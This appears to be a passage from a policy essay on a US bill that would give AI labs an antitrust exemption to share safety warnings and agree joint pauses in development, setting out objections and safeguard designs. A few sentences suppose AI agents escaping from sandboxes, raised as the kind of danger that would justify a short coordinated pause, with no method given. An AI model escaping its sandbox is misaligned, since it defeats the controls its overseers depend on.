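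Just Security gives two examples of what such assurance could achieve. An executive order asks labs to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before release. Several labs might willingly give it 90, but any lab that did so alone would reach the market 60 days later than it needed to. The second example is distillation. If three labs have comparable models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them, so two labs that restrict their models for 90 days do not delay copying if the third sells to everyone on the first day.

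These examples also explain why the bill has such varied support. Banks wants to protect America's lead in the AI race, while many who call for a pacing agreement want the race to slow down. The bill's wording would serve both aims, but a joint limit on access does not slow development of the next model, since the labs could keep using the current one to build it.

### Whether existing law already does enough

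Many antitrust specialists think the labs have exaggerated the problem. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also suggested that existing rules can accommodate safety work. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express.

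These officials' agreement across party lines is impressive, but most of it concerns safety work that leaves each lab free to set its own pace. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that Vinson & Elkins, the law firm where Miller works, considers joint tests and threat warnings lawful under the rule of reason, but thinks the rule is a weak basis for a pact to slow innovation. People who want a cap can therefore accept nearly everything the officials said and still need an antitrust exemption.

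Within three days of Lehane's remark, the subscribers in *Buist* were citing his account of the talks as evidence of a conspiracy. They may well lose, but the episode supports the labs' complaint that customers can sue over conversations that officials regard as harmless. But the talks went ahead without a waiver, so antitrust fears evidently don't stop all cooperation.

Some labs may also be using antitrust law as an excuse. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep them from cooperating. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that companies lose their excuse for staying silent once they can coordinate on threats without legal risk. That is a good reason to protect the sharing of warnings, where relief does customers little harm. If labs still kept quiet, it would be clear that the law had not been the main problem.

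Finding out whether labs need antitrust protection is a poor reason to exempt an agreement that caps their pace. Labs that turned out not to need the exemption could meanwhile use it to hold back products, which would harm customers.

### Protection for the largest labs

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objects most to the combination of requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. In his view, the companies were asking for both barriers against new competitors and permission not to compete with each other. He stressed that this was a personal opinion and that Trump would set the policy.

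David Sacks made a related complaint about Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture". According to Ya Libnan, he argues that a large lab can spread the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments over a single family of models, while a company that adapts many small models for business customers can't. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, considers the waiver another attempt by Silicon Valley's leaders to shape the rules in their favour. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers and regulators have also asked whether the waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

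Ferguson has identified a real danger, but Congress need not grant both regulation and an exemption, because they are partly substitutes. Congress could refuse the exemption and order each lab to wait instead. It could also pass the exemption alone, which would not give the labs a new regulatory barrier to protect them. Sacks's point about fixed costs counts against some kinds of regulation but hardly applies to an exemption that companies may use or ignore.

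An exemption alone can still hurt newcomers. A cap that binds only the leaders should help smaller companies catch up, and the Banks–Schiff bill is open to startups as well as to the labs in the Frontier Model Forum. But the bill does not restrict agreements to the companies' own AI. Read literally, it could let the leading labs agree with a supplier of computing power to deny it to a smaller rival whose model they called dangerous. The bill's ban on boycotts would not help the rival, because it applies only to sharing information and assistance. The labs would have to convince a court that safety was their exclusive purpose, but a startup could run out of money before the case ended.

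Congress could close this gap with one sentence limiting each agreement to the parties' own models. It would then be much harder to argue that the exemption helps the leading labs keep rivals out, although those labs could still agree to stop improving their models.

### What else the labs might settle

Competitors who meet for a good reason sometimes make an anticompetitive agreement. Both groups of carmakers that faced antitrust cases over exhaust controls had started with legitimate technical cooperation. An AI lab's staff could attend a meeting about sandboxes and learn when a rival's next model would be ready.

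When labs share only warnings, fairly ordinary precautions can control the antitrust risk. Labs can send security engineers to meetings instead of sales executives, agree on a written agenda and have an antitrust lawyer present. The Banks–Schiff bill requires companies to have "reasonable internal controls" on how they use the information they receive.

Precautions are harder to apply to a joint delay, because the labs are negotiating launch dates and training plans. Suppose one lab plans to release a model in March and learns that its closest rival can't follow until August. It now knows it can keep its price high for five months, so customers could pay more even if the agreement doesn't cover prices.

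A neutral go-between, such as an embedded evaluator or a government office, could reduce the problem by collecting each lab's plans in confidence, calculating a common limit and telling the labs only that limit. The labs would still learn something about each other from the limit, but far less than they would by negotiating directly.

The bill does not require a go-between. Its list of conduct that stays illegal, which includes price fixing and dividing up markets, applies to information sharing but not to agreements on delay. A court would surely hold that fixing subscription prices was not exclusively about safety. But the bill omits CISA's ban on discussing customers and future plans, and Congress should at least explain why.

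### Who decides how much danger is acceptable

Gomez's broader objection is about democracy. If AI is as important as its makers claim, he wrote, its rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A two-year pause might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cancer treatment, and on this view labs have no special right to weigh one against the other for everybody else. The Legal 500's columnist, who is sympathetic to a slowdown, similarly thinks a decision affecting all humanity should not depend on a pact between competitors or a private lawsuit.

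Supporters of relief can answer that private companies already decide how much risk to accept. The public had no vote when OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release. If the labs can't agree to be more careful, competition pushes each of them towards the level of risk that its boldest rival accepts, which the public didn't choose either. Some coordination could bring the result closer to what most people want.

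How close an agreed limit comes to the right one depends on what the labs consider when they set it. Their employees share the danger of a catastrophe with everyone else, which is a reason to trust the labs with the worst risks. But the labs don't bear all the harm when a treatment arrives late or a service stops improving, and a slowdown could even raise their profits. They might therefore slow down too little for some dangers and too much for others.

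Gomez's argument is much more persuasive against a long cap than against a short delay. If a lab finds on a Tuesday that all the leading models can escape from a common type of sandbox, it makes sense for four companies to stop testing until Friday without waiting for Congress. If they want to stop training for a year, there is time for a public authority to decide. The Banks–Schiff bill requires only a notice from the labs in either case.

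### Designing an exemption

The table compares the earlier exemptions with the July bill, beginning with the objection that each safeguard is meant to answer.

| Objection | Safeguard | Section 708 | CISA | Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | Narrow subject matter | National defence | Cyber threats and defences | Six AI risks, but any kind of delay |
| Companies set the public's risk | Government approval | Required | Not required | Notice only, and only for delays |
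| Rivals may settle other things | Government chair | Yes, while companies draft the agreement | No | No |
| Customers can't see the deal | Public record | Announced meetings and transcripts, with exceptions for secrets | No | Notices stay secret |
| Leaders may shut out newcomers | Open membership | Outsiders can normally attend drafting meetings | No requirement | No requirement |
| The exemption outlives its purpose | Expiry date | Agreements end after five years unless renewed | The Act itself expires | None |
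| Rivals may coordinate prices | Ban on commercial talk | Depends on the terms the government approves | Covers prices, customers and future plans | Covers prices and costs, but not in agreements on delay |

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act addresses most of the objections to antitrust relief, but it is slow. Officials have to announce meetings, write findings and approve an agreement while the models keep improving. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA) is fast because it covers conduct that rarely hurts anyone. A sensible AI exemption would use CISA's rules for warnings and something closer to section 708 for agreements to slow down.

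Safety warnings between labs need little government supervision. Congress could let any developer share technical details of an escape, a security hole or a dangerous ability, as long as nobody discussed prices, customers or launch plans. Those limits would provide most of the protection against collusion. Having a government official chair the meetings would add delay and might discourage labs from admitting mistakes, since that official could later investigate them.

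A joint delay needs approval from someone who answers to the public. Congress could let labs begin one immediately in an emergency, with the agreement lapsing after, say, 14 days unless the government approved it. Longer delays could last 90 days at a time. At each renewal, the labs would have to show what they had learned, which would address the objection that a delay may achieve nothing.

A public transcript that explained how agents escaped could teach others to do the same, so the secrecy in the Banks–Schiff bill makes some sense. But it goes too far, because customers might never learn that the companies they pay had agreed to hold back better products. The government could immediately publish the companies' names, the limit they agreed to and its end date, and release the technical details after everyone had repaired the flaw.

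Open membership has a similar drawback, because the more companies receive a warning, the more likely one of them is to leak it. But if only the leading labs attend, they will know about dangers that smaller developers don't know about, and they can write limits that suit themselves. Letting any developer join on the same security terms would be fairer than letting the existing members choose who joins.

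Antitrust exemptions can last for decades. Congress largely exempted insurance from federal antitrust law in 1945 and did not withdraw the exemption for health insurers until 2021. An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider the exemption, which seems essential in a field where the leading models change every few months. The drawback is that Congress can let a useful law expire because it is busy with an unrelated spending fight, as happened with CISA. A five-year term with a fixed date for an official review would reduce that risk. Agreements already in force could also run to the end of their 90 days, so that a lapse would not suddenly expose compliant labs to antitrust liability.

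Antitrust relief would allow labs to agree to slow down but would not make them join, so a lab that expected to win the race could still refuse to sign. A government that chaired the talks might persuade that lab, or might be less interested in slowing down than the labs were.

### State and foreign law

The Banks–Schiff bill would probably block most state antitrust claims over a protected agreement, because it borrows CISA's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. It is less certain to block claims under other state laws, such as California's unfair competition law, which covers much more than antitrust and which four nonprofits are already using against the labs. The bill also wouldn't help the defendants in *Buist* if they did agree to slow down in September, because it protects agreements on delay only when the companies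 have notified the Justice Department beforehand.

Congress can't exempt the labs from European law, and under *Wood Pulp* a US statute that merely allowed a cap would not be a defence in Europe. The labs could ask the European Commission for an informal guidance letter, which it offers on new questions. In April 2020 it gave similar reassurance to drugmakers that wanted to coordinate supplies of hospital medicines during the pandemic. But a favourable letter would not bind national courts, and an agreement to make more medicine is much easier to approve than one to improve AI more slowly.
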